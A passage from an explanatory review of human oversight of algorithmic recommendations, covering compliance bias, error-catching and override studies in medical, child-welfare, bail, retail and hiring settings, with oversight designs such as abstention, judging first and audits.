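| 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 7.5 |

Participants' average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Every recommendation in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the errors there and let about four in ten through. The catch rate in the earlier blocks can't be worked out from accuracy alone, because those blocks mixed right and wrong recommendations. But in the first block, participants did worse than if they had followed every recommendation, which would have given 90% accuracy. They must have wrongly overruled roughly one or two of the nine correct recommendations on average, depending on how often they caught the single error.

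Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then revise their answer. Schlicker and colleagues expected this technique, which psychologists call cognitive forcing, to help people catch errors. In the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. Based on the spread of scores in each group, the 95% interval for that gap is roughly −2 to 27 percentage points. This is weak evidence that judging first made people less accurate, but any benefit was probably very small.

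In the group that judged before seeing the AI's answer, first answers were about as accurate in the last block as in the first, so the recordings had not become harder. In the last block, all participants whose first answer was right disagreed with the AI, so the drop in accuracy between first and final answers must have come from participants who gave up a correct diagnosis for the AI's. They faced no penalty for overriding the AI, so compliance bias is an unlikely explanation.

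After ten consecutive wrong recommendations, only six participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18 (37.5%), still a minority.

The stated accuracy of 96% may be partly responsible. If a listener who is right 75% of the time disagrees with an AI that is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, the AI is wrong in only about 11% of their disagreements. Anyone who believed the instructions would therefore have good reason to defer. Participants needed to notice that they were disagreeing with the AI much more often than its stated accuracy would predict. The table suggests that this would have been hard to notice in the second and third blocks and obvious only in the fourth.

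Some participants seem to have doubted themselves rather than the AI. In the group that judged first, confidence in their initial answers fell over the experiment, although their accuracy did not. That confidence had dropped noticeably by the third block, while trust in the AI had dropped noticeably only by the fourth. Schlicker and colleagues think people may have questioned their own judgement before they questioned the AI, but describe this part of the analysis as exploratory.

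The paper proposes two possible standards for successful oversight. The first is that the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they should do no worse than the person alone. Participants did worse than the AI alone in the first block and worse than unassisted people in the other three. The first standard is very easy to meet when the AI is failing, because in a yes-or-no task, tossing a coin will beat any system that is right less than half the time. Participants' 58% accuracy in the last block easily meets this standard but is only slightly better than a coin toss.

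The experiment probably does not give a realistic catch rate for hospitals. Participants judged isolated recordings without seeing a patient, and real systems rarely go from 90% to 0% accuracy within 40 cases. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness could have contributed to the decline, although the accuracy of their first answers stayed steady, which counts against that. Schlicker and colleagues found no sign that experience changed the results, but with only 11 experienced doctors they could easily have missed a difference.

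### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

The findings from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, are more encouraging. Workers at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to score each report from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation. Workers could close such a report only with a supervisor's approval.

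The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zeros instead of the real values, so the tool had displayed some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores workers had seen and the actions they had taken up to December 2017.

Workers overrode 34% of all the mandatory labels they saw, and 43% of those that the recalculation showed to be wrong. They must therefore have overridden less than 34% of the correct labels. They were better than chance at telling wrong labels from correct ones, even though every override required a supervisor's approval. They still went ahead with an investigation in 57% of the cases where the label was wrong.

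Workers were better at recognizing scores that were too low. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, compared with about 30% of the others. The outcomes suggest that many of these decisions were right. The county opened a case for more than half of the investigated reports whose scores had been too low, but for 15% of the other investigated reports in that range. Opening a case is also a human judgement, but it comes after a social worker has visited the family.

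A "wrong" score in this study is one that differs from the recalculated score, not one that failed to predict what happened to the child. A report that scored 18 but should have scored 17 should not have received a mandatory label, but investigating it may well have been the right decision. A worker who closed a correctly labelled report may also have had good reasons, because the county wanted workers to consider what the caller had said as well as the score. The 57% is therefore probably an overestimate of the share of wrong labels that led to a bad decision.

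### Why the hotline workers may have done better

The hotline workers caught 43% of errors, compared with 58% in the last heart-sound block, but the two rates have very different baselines. Random guessing would have caught half of the errors in the heart-sound task. The hotline workers overrode fewer than 34% of the correct labels, so something about the wrong labels clearly led them to override those more often.

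The workers had good information besides the faulty score. They had heard the caller, and they could still open the underlying records, which the fault had not affected. A worker who saw a low score for a family with a long history of abuse reports could look up that history. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had only the recording, two pictures of it and a few facts about the patient, with no independent source to consult when they disagreed with the AI.

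Hotline workers had also made these decisions without the tool before August 2016. The researchers consider that experience important and wonder whether people hired afterwards would do as well. In the heart-sound experiment, by contrast, 46% of participants reported no professional experience. The hotline tool gave no reasons for its scores, which may have helped. An explanation might have persuaded workers not to look at the original records, although it might instead have exposed the fault sooner.

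Supervisors may also deserve some of the credit. The data record final decisions, so an override of a mandatory label appears only if a supervisor approved it. If supervisors mostly refused to close reports that deserved the label, the final decisions would look better than the workers' own choices. Requiring approval can both deter overrides and filter out bad ones, and these data cannot separate the two effects.

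Neither study isolates how making overrides harder affects the share of errors reviewers catch. In the heart-sound experiment, overriding was not made harder for anyone. At the hotline, the approval requirement began at the same time as the scores and applied to every report with a mandatory label, whether the label was right or wrong.

The fault at the hotline did allow a rough comparison. Some reports that should have had a mandatory label displayed a lower score, so workers could close them without a supervisor's approval. Workers investigated these reports about as often as those that did carry the label, even when the displayed score was more than 12 points too low. If the approval requirement strongly deterred workers from closing reports, we would expect them to have closed more of the reports that did not need approval. But the investigation rate for reports that deserved the label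 rose from 58% before the tool to 71% afterwards, which is hard to explain if neither the label nor the approval requirement had any effect. The reports with wrong scores may also have differed from the others, perhaps because the families had longer records that the faulty queries missed but workers could easily see. A cleaner test would put the mandatory label on every report scoring 18 or more, but require a supervisor's approval for only a random half of them.

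## Would the overrides that never happen have improved decisions?

Whatever discourages reviewers from overriding an algorithm prevents mistaken overrides as well as corrections. If most of the prevented overrides would have been mistakes, compliance bias makes decisions more accurate, and the blame or paperwork that causes it does some good. Several studies support this objection. Dell'Acqua's recruiters, for example, would have done better if they had never overridden the more accurate AI.

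### The break-even condition

If a share p of a reviewer's overrides are right (her override precision), each override prevents 2p − 1 errors on average, as shown earlier. So when all errors do equal harm, her overrides help only if p is above 50%.

When harms differ, let a be the harm of the error that a right override prevents, and b the harm of the error that a mistaken one creates. Overrides then help only if

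p > b ÷ (a + b).

The table illustrates this with a judge whose court considers a release followed by a new crime twice as harmful as a needless detention.

| Override | Harm prevented if right (a) | Harm caused if mistaken (b) | Break-even precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing against advice to detain | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| Detaining against advice to release | 2 | 1 | 33% |

If half of the judge's overrides in each direction are right, her releases do harm on balance and her detentions do good. The difference between the two directions is larger for brain scans if a missed bleed is ten times as bad as a needless test. A radiologist who dismisses the software's flags then has to be right more than 91% of the time to do more good than harm, while one who orders tests the software did not recommend has to be right only 9% of the time. An institution therefore needs to measure how often overrides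 are right separately for each direction.

### Measuring bail overrides when detained defendants leave no outcome

Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges could override the algorithm for any reason, and did so in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention. These decisions are difficult to evaluate because nobody knows how the detained defendants would have behaved if released.

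The researchers got around this by using the court's shift system, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone with a risk score below a given level, so their results show how that whole group behaves, including the people other judges would have detained. For all the judges, the researchers plotted release rates against the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and extended the trend to a release rate of 100%. They repeated this for a range of risk scores to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm alone had chosen whom to release. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate.

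Holding the release rate fixed keeps a judge from looking worse just for being more lenient than the algorithm's designers. It also removes the need to decide how much each kind of error matters. Suppose a judge and the algorithm each release 830 of the same 1,000 defendants, but 20 more of the judge's 830 go on to miss court or be arrested. The judge must then have jailed 20 more people who would have behaved well. That is 20 more errors of each kind, so the judge has done worse however the court weighs them.

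The actual figures were close to these. Judges released 83% of defendants, and the rate of missed court dates and new arrests among those released was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm, or about 20 more people per 1,000 defendants. The researchers found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. They also estimate that 69% did worse than a lottery releasing the same share of defendants, though this figure is imprecise, with a standard error of 14 percentage points.

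If the judges had followed every recommendation, they would have released about 84% of defendants, nearly the same share as they actually did. About 13.8% of those released would have missed court or been arrested, compared with 15.9% of those the judges actually released. The objection therefore seems correct in this city, because a deterrent strong enough to stop every override would have improved decisions.

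The result may not apply to other kinds of reviewer. These judges usually made up their minds from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and the hearings generally lasted less than five minutes. They had far less chance to gather private information than the child-welfare workers who had spoken to the caller. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, also notes that 62 judges is a small sample.

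### What the better judges did differently

The better and weaker judges used the algorithm's inputs in largely similar ways, but differed in how they used the other information in the report. Weaker judges were less likely than better ones to release defendants who had no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. Weaker judges were also more likely to release defendants for whom a court officer had noted an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct.

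Weaker judges also reacted to irrelevant events. After they heard the case of a defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts. Better judges' release rates barely changed. The violent case provided almost no information about the later defendants, and the rate of misconduct among those released did not detectably fall.

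The better judges would be hard to exempt from a deterrent because they are difficult to identify in advance. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who they were, although former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Past performance is a better guide. Judges' results in the first half of their cases correlated at 0.64 with their results in the second half, after allowing for statistical noise. But the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rank them reliably.

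### Bad overrides in shops, hiring and lending

Retail managers in one study did even worse than most of the judges. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes managers who could override a model's advice on stocking products. In one product category, they overrode it 48% of the time. The researchers thought 38% of all decisions were overrides the managers probably should not have made. That leaves about 10% that were improvements, for an override precision of about 21%. Discouraging every override would have prevented 38 bad ones per 100 decisions and lost 10 good ones. The managers' overrides would have done as much good as harm only if each error they corrected was nearly four times as serious as each one they created.

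Other overrides are bad because the reviewer wants something that the institution does not. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Participants chose one applicant from each pair for a job or a loan. They earned more if the person they hired did well at adding up numbers, or if the person they lent to returned more of the money. Some participants saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, some saw grades from a "generic" AI that favoured men and Germans, and the rest had no AI. The instructions stated which kind of AI participants had.

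Most participants would have earned significantly more by always following either AI. But even when one applicant's grade was two steps higher than the other's, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Participants with the fair AI overrode it partly to favour the types of applicant they had earlier said they preferred. Because they could override it, these preferences affected their choices about as much as they did among participants with no AI.

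Discouraging overrides of the fair AI would have made these decisions more accurate and less discriminatory. Discouraging overrides of the generic AI would probably also have made them more accurate, but more discriminatory, because its advice pushed participants towards choosing men and Germans. Participants followed the two AIs about equally often, so they did little to protect against the discriminatory one. Whether discouraging overrides of the generic AI would be an improvement depends on whether the institution counts a discriminatory choice as an error.

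Reviewers can also leave alone the recommendations that most need changing. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* describes an experiment in which Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university, to predict people's scores on a maths test from short profiles. The students could get an estimate from either a statistical model or other people, and knew that the two were equally accurate on average. When they had to accept the estimate unchanged, they chose the model 66% of the time. Letting them adjust it raised this by 7 percentage points, but their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. They adjusted estimates with large errors less often, and by smaller amounts, than estimates with small errors.

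The increase in uptake is a reason not to discourage adjustments. The increase would not have mattered much in this experiment, where the alternative was as accurate as the model. It could matter more where the alternative is a person's unaided guess, because staff who have a choice may avoid an algorithm that their institution makes hard to override.

### Where overriding looks better

In other settings, overrides seem to do little harm and may help. *Does AI help humans make better decisions* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. The trial tested the Public Safety Assessment, the tool that New Jersey judges use. In each of 1,891 cases, a judge either released the defendant without a deposit or required cash bail. The judge saw the tool's recommendation in a random half of the cases.

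Seeing the recommendation made the judge about 5.6 percentage points more likely to agree with it, but did not detectably change the share of wrong decisions. The researchers could measure changes in that share without seeing how defendants given cash bail would have behaved without it. They assigned cases at random, so the cases with and without recommendations should contain about the same share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if released without a deposit. If the judge releases two fewer such defendants per 100 cases after seeing recommendations, needless cash bail must have risen by two per 100.

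The trial had no group of cases that the tool decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range for how well it would have done. Even so, they found that it would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions are clearly preferable if needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as harmful as a release that ends in a new arrest. At the lower ratios the researchers tried, the data do not show whether the judge or the tool did better.

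The Dane County tool was harsher than the judge, so in most disagreements it recommended cash bail and the judge did not require it. Overriding a tool that is too harsh can help even if the judge is no better than the tool at telling which defendants are risky. Angelova and colleagues deliberately exclude this benefit from their bail study by comparing judges with the algorithm at the same release rate. A reviewer can therefore improve decisions either by ranking people more accurately or by correcting a badly chosen cut-off, and deterring overrides discourages both.

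Parole officers in Georgia also seem to have done fairly well when overriding an algorithm's recommendations. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) used records of people released on parole between 2013 and 2015. A risk score from 1 to 10 determined whether the algorithm recommended standard, high or specialized supervision, but the officer could choose a different level. Among 8,352 parolees with scores near a cut-off, officers chose stricter supervision than recommended for 1,254 and more lenient supervision for 941. Stricter supervision reduced reoffending, while more lenient supervision had no significant effect on it and presumably saved officers' time.

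This is weaker evidence of good judgement than it looks. Close supervision may reduce reoffending whoever receives it, so officers might have got the same result by choosing parolees at random. The study found no significant effect from lenient overrides, but they could still have raised reoffending modestly. The estimates also depend on the department having assigned officers to parolees at random. Still, nothing in the study suggests that deterring overrides would have helped.

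### Which overrides would a deterrent prevent?

Whether discouraging overrides improves decisions depends on how many of the prevented overrides would have been right. The share of all overrides that are right isn't enough to determine this, because a deterrent prevents only some of them. If 40% of a reviewer's overrides are right overall, but 60% of the ones she gives up would have been right, the deterrent makes her results worse.

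A cost on overriding works best as a filter if the reviewer is surer when she is right. Suppose she makes 100 overrides, 40 right and 60 mistaken, for a value of −20. A new cost then stops the 50 she is least sure about:

| The reviewer's confidence | Right overrides prevented | Mistaken overrides prevented | Value of the remaining 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher when she is right | 10 | 40 | +10 |
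| Unrelated to whether she is right | 20 | 30 | −10 |
| Higher when she is mistaken | 30 | 20 | −30 |

When people's confidence doesn't indicate whether they are right, the burden of overriding halves the damage that overrides do, but the remaining overrides still don't help, so the best policy is to stop them all. Confidence could have become misleading in this way for the judges who grew harsher after hearing an unrelated violent case, if that case made them surer that the next defendant was dangerous.

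Penalizing mistaken overrides can also deter skilled reviewers more than unskilled ones. Suppose two reviewers each make 50 overrides. One is 80% sure of each and gets 40 right, while the other is 95% sure of each and gets only 20 right. With no penalty, their combined value is 30 − 10 = 20. A penalty of 8 per mistaken override raises the threshold to 90%, as in the earlier examples. The skilled reviewer then stops overriding while the overconfident one continues, so the combined value falls to −10. Override precision falls from 60% to 40%, whereas a higher penalty raised it for a single calibrated reviewer.

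The burdens that reviewers actually face are also poorly targeted. In more than half of the overrides in the bail study, judges detained someone the algorithm had recommended releasing. Such decisions rarely expose a judge to blame, so fear of blame would mainly discourage the other overrides, in which judges released people against the algorithm's advice.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) comes closest to testing this kind of pressure. It compares bail judges who faced competitive partisan elections with judges who did not. Just before an election, judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, and their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards. Missed court dates and new arrests changed little. If the prevented overrides had mostly been dangerous releases, we might expect both to fall noticeably.

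But the test may be too weak to detect an effect. According to the election study's online appendix, the algorithm recommended detention in 20% of cases. If the release rate for those defendants had fallen by 10 percentage points, judges would have released only two fewer people per 100 cases. Even if one of those two would have missed court or been arrested, the overall rate of missed court dates or arrests would have fallen by only one percentage point. The result is evidence against the idea that scrutiny greatly improves decisions, but it does not show that the missing overrides would have improved them.

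### Blocking overrides at random

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments at Zalando, a European online fashion retailer, that give more direct evidence about overrides that never happen. An algorithm sets the discount on each product, and managers can override it with a larger one. The researchers blocked a random selection of these overrides without the managers' knowledge, so they could compare products whose overrides took effect with similar products whose overrides were blocked.

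The first experiment covered about 32,000 products in 12 countries and lasted 15 days. It included only the half of overrides that the company's forecasts ranked as worst for profit margins. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut sales by 65%, and increased profit by an estimated 237%. That percentage is probably so large because some of these products were losing money, which left little profit to compare the gain with.

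The second experiment covered 650,000 products in eight countries and blocked overrides of all qualities for 13 days. Among products with a proposed override, revenue fell by 38% and profit did not change significantly. The average conceals a split:

| Overrides blocked | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Worse half, first experiment | Large increase |
| Worse half, second experiment | Increase, but not statistically significant |
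| Better half, second experiment | Decrease |
| All, second experiment | No significant change |

The bad overrides happened partly because managers set the same discount in every country, while the algorithm adjusts it to local demand. The good ones may have drawn on managers' knowledge of fashion trends that the algorithm's data did not yet include. The experiments were too short to show the full cost of unsold stock, so they may make blocking overrides look better than it is.

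These results support the objection for the worse half of overrides and contradict it for the better half. They do not show that making overrides harder would screen out the worse half and keep the better one. Zalando sorted overrides by their forecast effect on margins, whereas extra paperwork would sort them by how strongly managers felt. A manager who distrusts algorithms might feel strongly about a bad discount, and one with a useful hunch about a trend might not bother with the form.

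### When the algorithm starts to fail

Records of past overrides are also weak evidence of how useful overriding will be if the algorithm gets worse. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) cites research in which human adjustments improved accuracy when an algorithm's forecast was deficient or people had important knowledge that it lacked. A reviewer whose overrides used to make decisions worse can therefore start to improve them.

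Suppose a reviewer is right in 75% of cases, her mistakes are unrelated to the algorithm's, and she overrides it whenever they disagree. The table shows the results for 1,000 yes-or-no cases.

| Algorithm's accuracy | Errors corrected | Right recommendations spoiled | Override precision | Error-correcting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 75 | 225 | 25% | −150 |
| 60% | 300 | 150 | 67% | +150 |

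The reviewer is the same in both rows. Whether her overrides help or do harm depends on whether she is more accurate than the algorithm. An institution that has only seen the algorithm working well would find a precision of 25% and reasonably decide to discourage her from overriding it.

If a deterrent prevents four-fifths of her overrides at random, it prevents 120 errors per 1,000 cases while the algorithm works well and adds 120 when the algorithm fails. It therefore reduces total errors if the algorithm works well more than half the time. If errors during a failure do ten times as much harm, perhaps because they all fall on the same group of patients, the deterrent reduces total harm only if the algorithm fails less than about 9% of the time. Many algorithms probably fail less often than that, so the risk of failure does not by itself defeat the case for discouraging bad overrides.

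The example also favors the reviewer by assuming she sticks to her own opinion, which participants in the heart-sound experiment did not always do.

### When compliance bias helps

Compliance bias can improve decisions when reviewers are overconfident or have goals that the institution rightly doesn't share. This is most likely when the algorithm is reliable for the cases at hand and the reviewer has little information that the algorithm lacks. The bail judges who decided from a short report fit this description, as do most of the professionals who overrode the fair AI.

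Compliance bias does harm when the overrides that reviewers give up would have been right often enough to break even. If a reviewer is well calibrated and shares the institution's aims, every override that a deterrent prevents meets this condition. Harm is also likely when reviewers have good information of their own, when the algorithm's cut-off is badly chosen, or when the algorithm has begun to fail unnoticed.

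Most institutions probably have reviewers of both kinds, so a small deterrent to overriding is safer than a large one. It can discourage casual overrides while still letting a reviewer with strong evidence act on it, although it will not stop someone who is confidently wrong. If an institution would gain from preventing nearly every override, its reviewers are not improving accuracy and could be useful only if the algorithm breaks down. But reviewers who expect to accept every recommendation have little reason to keep checking, so they may not notice a breakdown.

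## Can oversight be designed to correct errors even when overriding is costly?

Even if an institution can't remove the blame or paperwork that discourages overrides, it can still change what the algorithm recommends, when the algorithm gives no recommendation, and what reviewers do before and after they decide. Theory supports several such changes, but most available trials involved people who faced no penalty for overriding.

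### Giving the over-followed recommendation less often

McLaughlin and Spiess first consider an algorithm that must always recommend one of two actions. If reviewers follow one of the recommendations too readily, they propose that the algorithm give it less often. For example, if judges fear blame only for releasing defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining, it should recommend detention in fewer cases, so that the fear affects fewer decisions.

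In their earlier example, the judge and the algorithm each see a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm's best cut-off for recommending detention is 0.5 without a penalty, but about 0.62 with a penalty of 8 for mistaken releases against advice. Per 1,000 defendants, the change has these effects:

| Cut-off for recommending detention | Needless detentions | Mistaken releases | All wrong decisions |
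|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 132 | 33 | 165 |
| 0.62 | 106 | 49 | 155 |

The judge would make 125 errors without the penalty. The penalty added 40, and the new cut-off removes about a quarter of those 40. It can't remove more because the judge adapts to it. A recommendation to release now covers riskier defendants, so she follows it only if her own number is below 0.69, down from 0.75.

The change also produces 16 more mistaken releases, the errors most likely to get a court into trouble, so courts may be reluctant to adopt it. For a penalty of 1, the best cut-off is 0.53, and moving to it prevents less than one error per 1,000. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that the cut-off should move in this direction only for small penalties and under some technical conditions.

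### Staying silent when the algorithm is unsure

Their second remedy is to let the algorithm make no recommendation in some cases. In the same example, with no penalty, it should recommend release when its number is below one-third, detention when it is above two-thirds, and nothing in between. With a penalty of 8, the best cut-offs are about 0.38 and 0.77.

| Design of the recommendations | Wrong decisions, no penalty | Wrong decisions, penalty of 8 |
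|---|---|---|
| Always recommend, cut-off 0.5 | 125 | 165 |
| Always recommend, best cut-off | 125 | 155 |
| Sometimes stay silent, best cut-offs | 83 | 96 |

Silence helps partly because the judge can infer from it that the algorithm's number is in the middle, which is useful even without a penalty. When there is a penalty, silence also lets her use her own judgment freely, since she has no recommendation to depart from. This is why it prevents 59 errors with the penalty and only 42 without it. Silence should also help when every override carries the same burden, such as filling in a form, because she has no recommendation to override.

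McLaughlin and Spiess prove that if withholding a recommendation causes no extra loss, some policy always does at least as well as both the judge alone and the algorithm alone. This is not guaranteed if the algorithm must always make a recommendation.

Withholding advice has a clearer downside when the judge would otherwise see a full risk score, because it can only remove information. In a second example, the chance of an offence is the average of the two numbers, so even a judge who knows both makes 333 wrong decisions per 1,000. If she treats any score above 50% as advice to detain, and faces a penalty of 8 for mistakenly releasing someone against that advice, she makes 354 wrong decisions per 1,000.

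The best symmetrical range of scores to withhold is from about 40% to 60%, which covers 41% of defendants. Withholding these scores reduces the penalized judge's errors to 340, but it would raise the errors of a judge who faces no penalty from 333 to 336.

These figures are based on the assumption that everyone treats a missing score as neutral. If a court came to see it as a sign of danger, judges could also expect blame for releasing defendants without a score.

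An AI's silence may also change how people treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied 455 people who made eight personal-finance decisions with an AI's help. For some participants, the AI stayed silent on two of the first six decisions, and the instructions said that it advised only when its input would be useful. On the last two decisions, everyone received advice that differed from their initial choice.

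Among participants who rated their own expertise highly, 38% switched to the AI's answer if it had always given advice, and 53% did if it had sometimes stayed silent. Among the others, the share fell from 73% to 68%, which could be chance. All the advice was sound, so greater acceptance was harmless here, but with a fallible AI, self-rated experts might also accept more errors. Silence may not explain the whole difference, because the AI that always gave advice sometimes told people to replace a good answer with an equally good one.

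### Aiming recommendations at people's mistakes

A recommendation matters only if it changes a decision. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) therefore propose designing recommendations for cases where people would otherwise make mistakes and are willing to take advice.

They tested this with 1,083 people who each made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. Whether an applicant was good depended on the job, which only the participant saw, and a personality type from A to E, which only the algorithm saw. All engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Participants saw a chart of these relationships and an explanation of their algorithm, and could earn a $2 bonus for a correct decision.

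A "predictive" algorithm recommended whatever was best for each personality type overall. A "complementary" one ignored the engineers because its designers assumed participants would hire them anyway. The two differed only for type E. Most type E applicants in sales and communications were bad, but the engineers raised the average enough for the predictive algorithm to recommend hiring all type E applicants. The complementary algorithm recommended hiring none of them, so participants had to override it to hire the engineers.

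| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Decisions against the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | n/a |
| Predictive | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Predictive, silent for types B and C | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Complementary | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Complementary, silent for types B and C | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The complementary algorithm would have done worse than the predictive one if participants had followed every recommendation, but it did better because they overrode it in the right cases. A perfectly rational participant could have made only one mistake in 25 with the last design, so its complexity probably confused people. Of the 961 participants who received recommendations, 376 answered at least one question about their algorithm incorrectly. The benefits were clearer among those who answered every question correctly.

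The experiment did not make overriding costly, which matters because this design depends on overrides. Participants knew for certain that every engineer was good, so a penalty for mistaken overrides would probably not have deterred them from hiring engineers, but having to fill out a form for every override might have. An institution that requires burdensome paperwork for overrides could therefore lose good engineers by adopting the complementary algorithm.

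McLaughlin and Spiess also propose designing recommendations from records of unaided decisions. The algorithm recommends the opposite of what people chose if reversing those choices would help on average. For example, unaided participants rejected about a third of type D applicants, all of whom were good, so the algorithm should recommend hiring type D. About 60% of type A applicants were bad, but most of those whom participants hired were good, so the algorithm should make no recommendation for type A instead of recommending against them.

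This requires knowing how the rejected applicants would have performed, and bail courts lack the equivalent information about detained defendants. It also assumes that people are at least as likely to follow a recommendation when their own decision would have been wrong as when it would have been right. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding more recommendations if that assumption seems doubtful.

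### Recording a judgment first

The workflow can be changed without changing the algorithm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several such changes, including having reviewers make an independent judgment before they see the recommendation, and describes such interventions as "known". Gaube and colleagues write that the conditions for effective oversight are not yet understood, which seems closer to the evidence.

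Having reviewers judge each case before they see the algorithm's recommendation mainly addresses low effort, because they have to look at the case before they can rely on the algorithm. It also leaves a record of their disagreements with it. It does not directly lower the threshold for overriding, although the mock-juror follow-up suggests that it could reduce blame.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own on complex cases. Those who judged first scored 82%, compared with 85% for those who saw the AI first. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −2 to 8 percentage points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI first scored 9 points higher. Judging first took about a minute longer per case, though that difference could be due to chance.

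The trial measured the quality of answers, not how many of the AI's errors the physicians caught. Physicians who made their own judgment first pasted their answers into the AI, and the researchers saw signs that its analysis, which was meant to be independent, shifted towards those answers. Institutions can avoid this by running the AI before giving it the reviewer's opinion.

Even when people judge a case before seeing the algorithm's recommendation, they sometimes abandon a correct judgment afterward. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reports a 7% rate of participants reversing correct independent assessments after wrong AI advice. Participants in the heart-sound experiment also made such reversals, and judging first brought no clear benefit there.

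### Paying people to think for themselves

Rewards can also encourage effort. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, model a reviewer who can accept an AI's answer or solve the problem herself. If solving it costs her λ in effort, she accepts the AI's answer unless her own chance of being right is higher by at least

λ ÷ (reward for a right answer + penalty for a wrong one).

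A bonus for correct independent answers can cancel compliance bias. Holstein and colleagues tested this by giving 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. One group received a bonus for every image they solved correctly themselves, and another received it only for those on which the AI was unsure. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus when AI was unsure |
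|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance. But many people claimed the bonus by choosing to solve an image and then submitting the AI's answer, especially when every image carried a bonus. Only the targeted bonus seems to have improved accuracy, and it also increased mental load. People who received it worked more slowly, so they gave roughly one fewer correct answer per person than the group with no bonus.

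The accuracy results are also less certain than they look. Holstein and colleagues report them as highly significant, but even the 7-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is only a quarter of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, a difference of that size could ordinarily be due to chance.

### Making acceptance as demanding as overriding

Requiring reviewers to give reasons whether they accept or override the algorithm lowers the threshold for overriding, because both choices then require equal work. Writing reasons may also make reviewers think harder, as it seemed to in Tao and colleagues' experiment with students.

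The main drawback of requiring reasons for every decision is the time it takes. At two minutes each, explaining 1,000 decisions would take 33 hours, while explaining only the 80 overrides among them would take less than three. An institution could instead require reasons in a random tenth of cases, chosen before the reviewer decides. This would take about three hours and still favour neither accepting nor overriding the algorithm.

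Auditing accepted recommendations can also lower the threshold, because it makes accepting an error risky and gives reviewers more reason to check. In the earlier 1,000-case example, a penalty of 8 for mistaken overrides stopped the reviewer from checking when a check reduced her payoff by 0.02. Suppose an auditor now rechecks a random share of the recommendations she accepts, finds every error among them, and imposes the same penalty for each.

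| Share of accepted recommendations audited | Override threshold | Her gain per case from checking, before effort | Error-correcting value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 0.015 | 0 |
| One in ten | 83% | 0.027 | 15 |
| One in five | 78% | 0.046 | 30 |

Auditing one in ten is enough to make checking worthwhile again, so she corrects the 15 errors she can recognize with certainty. With one in five audited, she also resumes making the overrides she is 80% sure about. The institution must do about 100 rechecks per 1,000 recommendations in the first case and 190 in the second. Real auditors would miss some errors, especially if they could see the algorithm's answer and deferred to it themselves.

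*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends auditing a sample of cases in which the human reviewer agreed with the algorithm, and Gaube and colleagues give the example of a senior radiologist who audits decisions. Neither source tests how much audits improve error correction.

### Planting errors and telling reviewers what they missed

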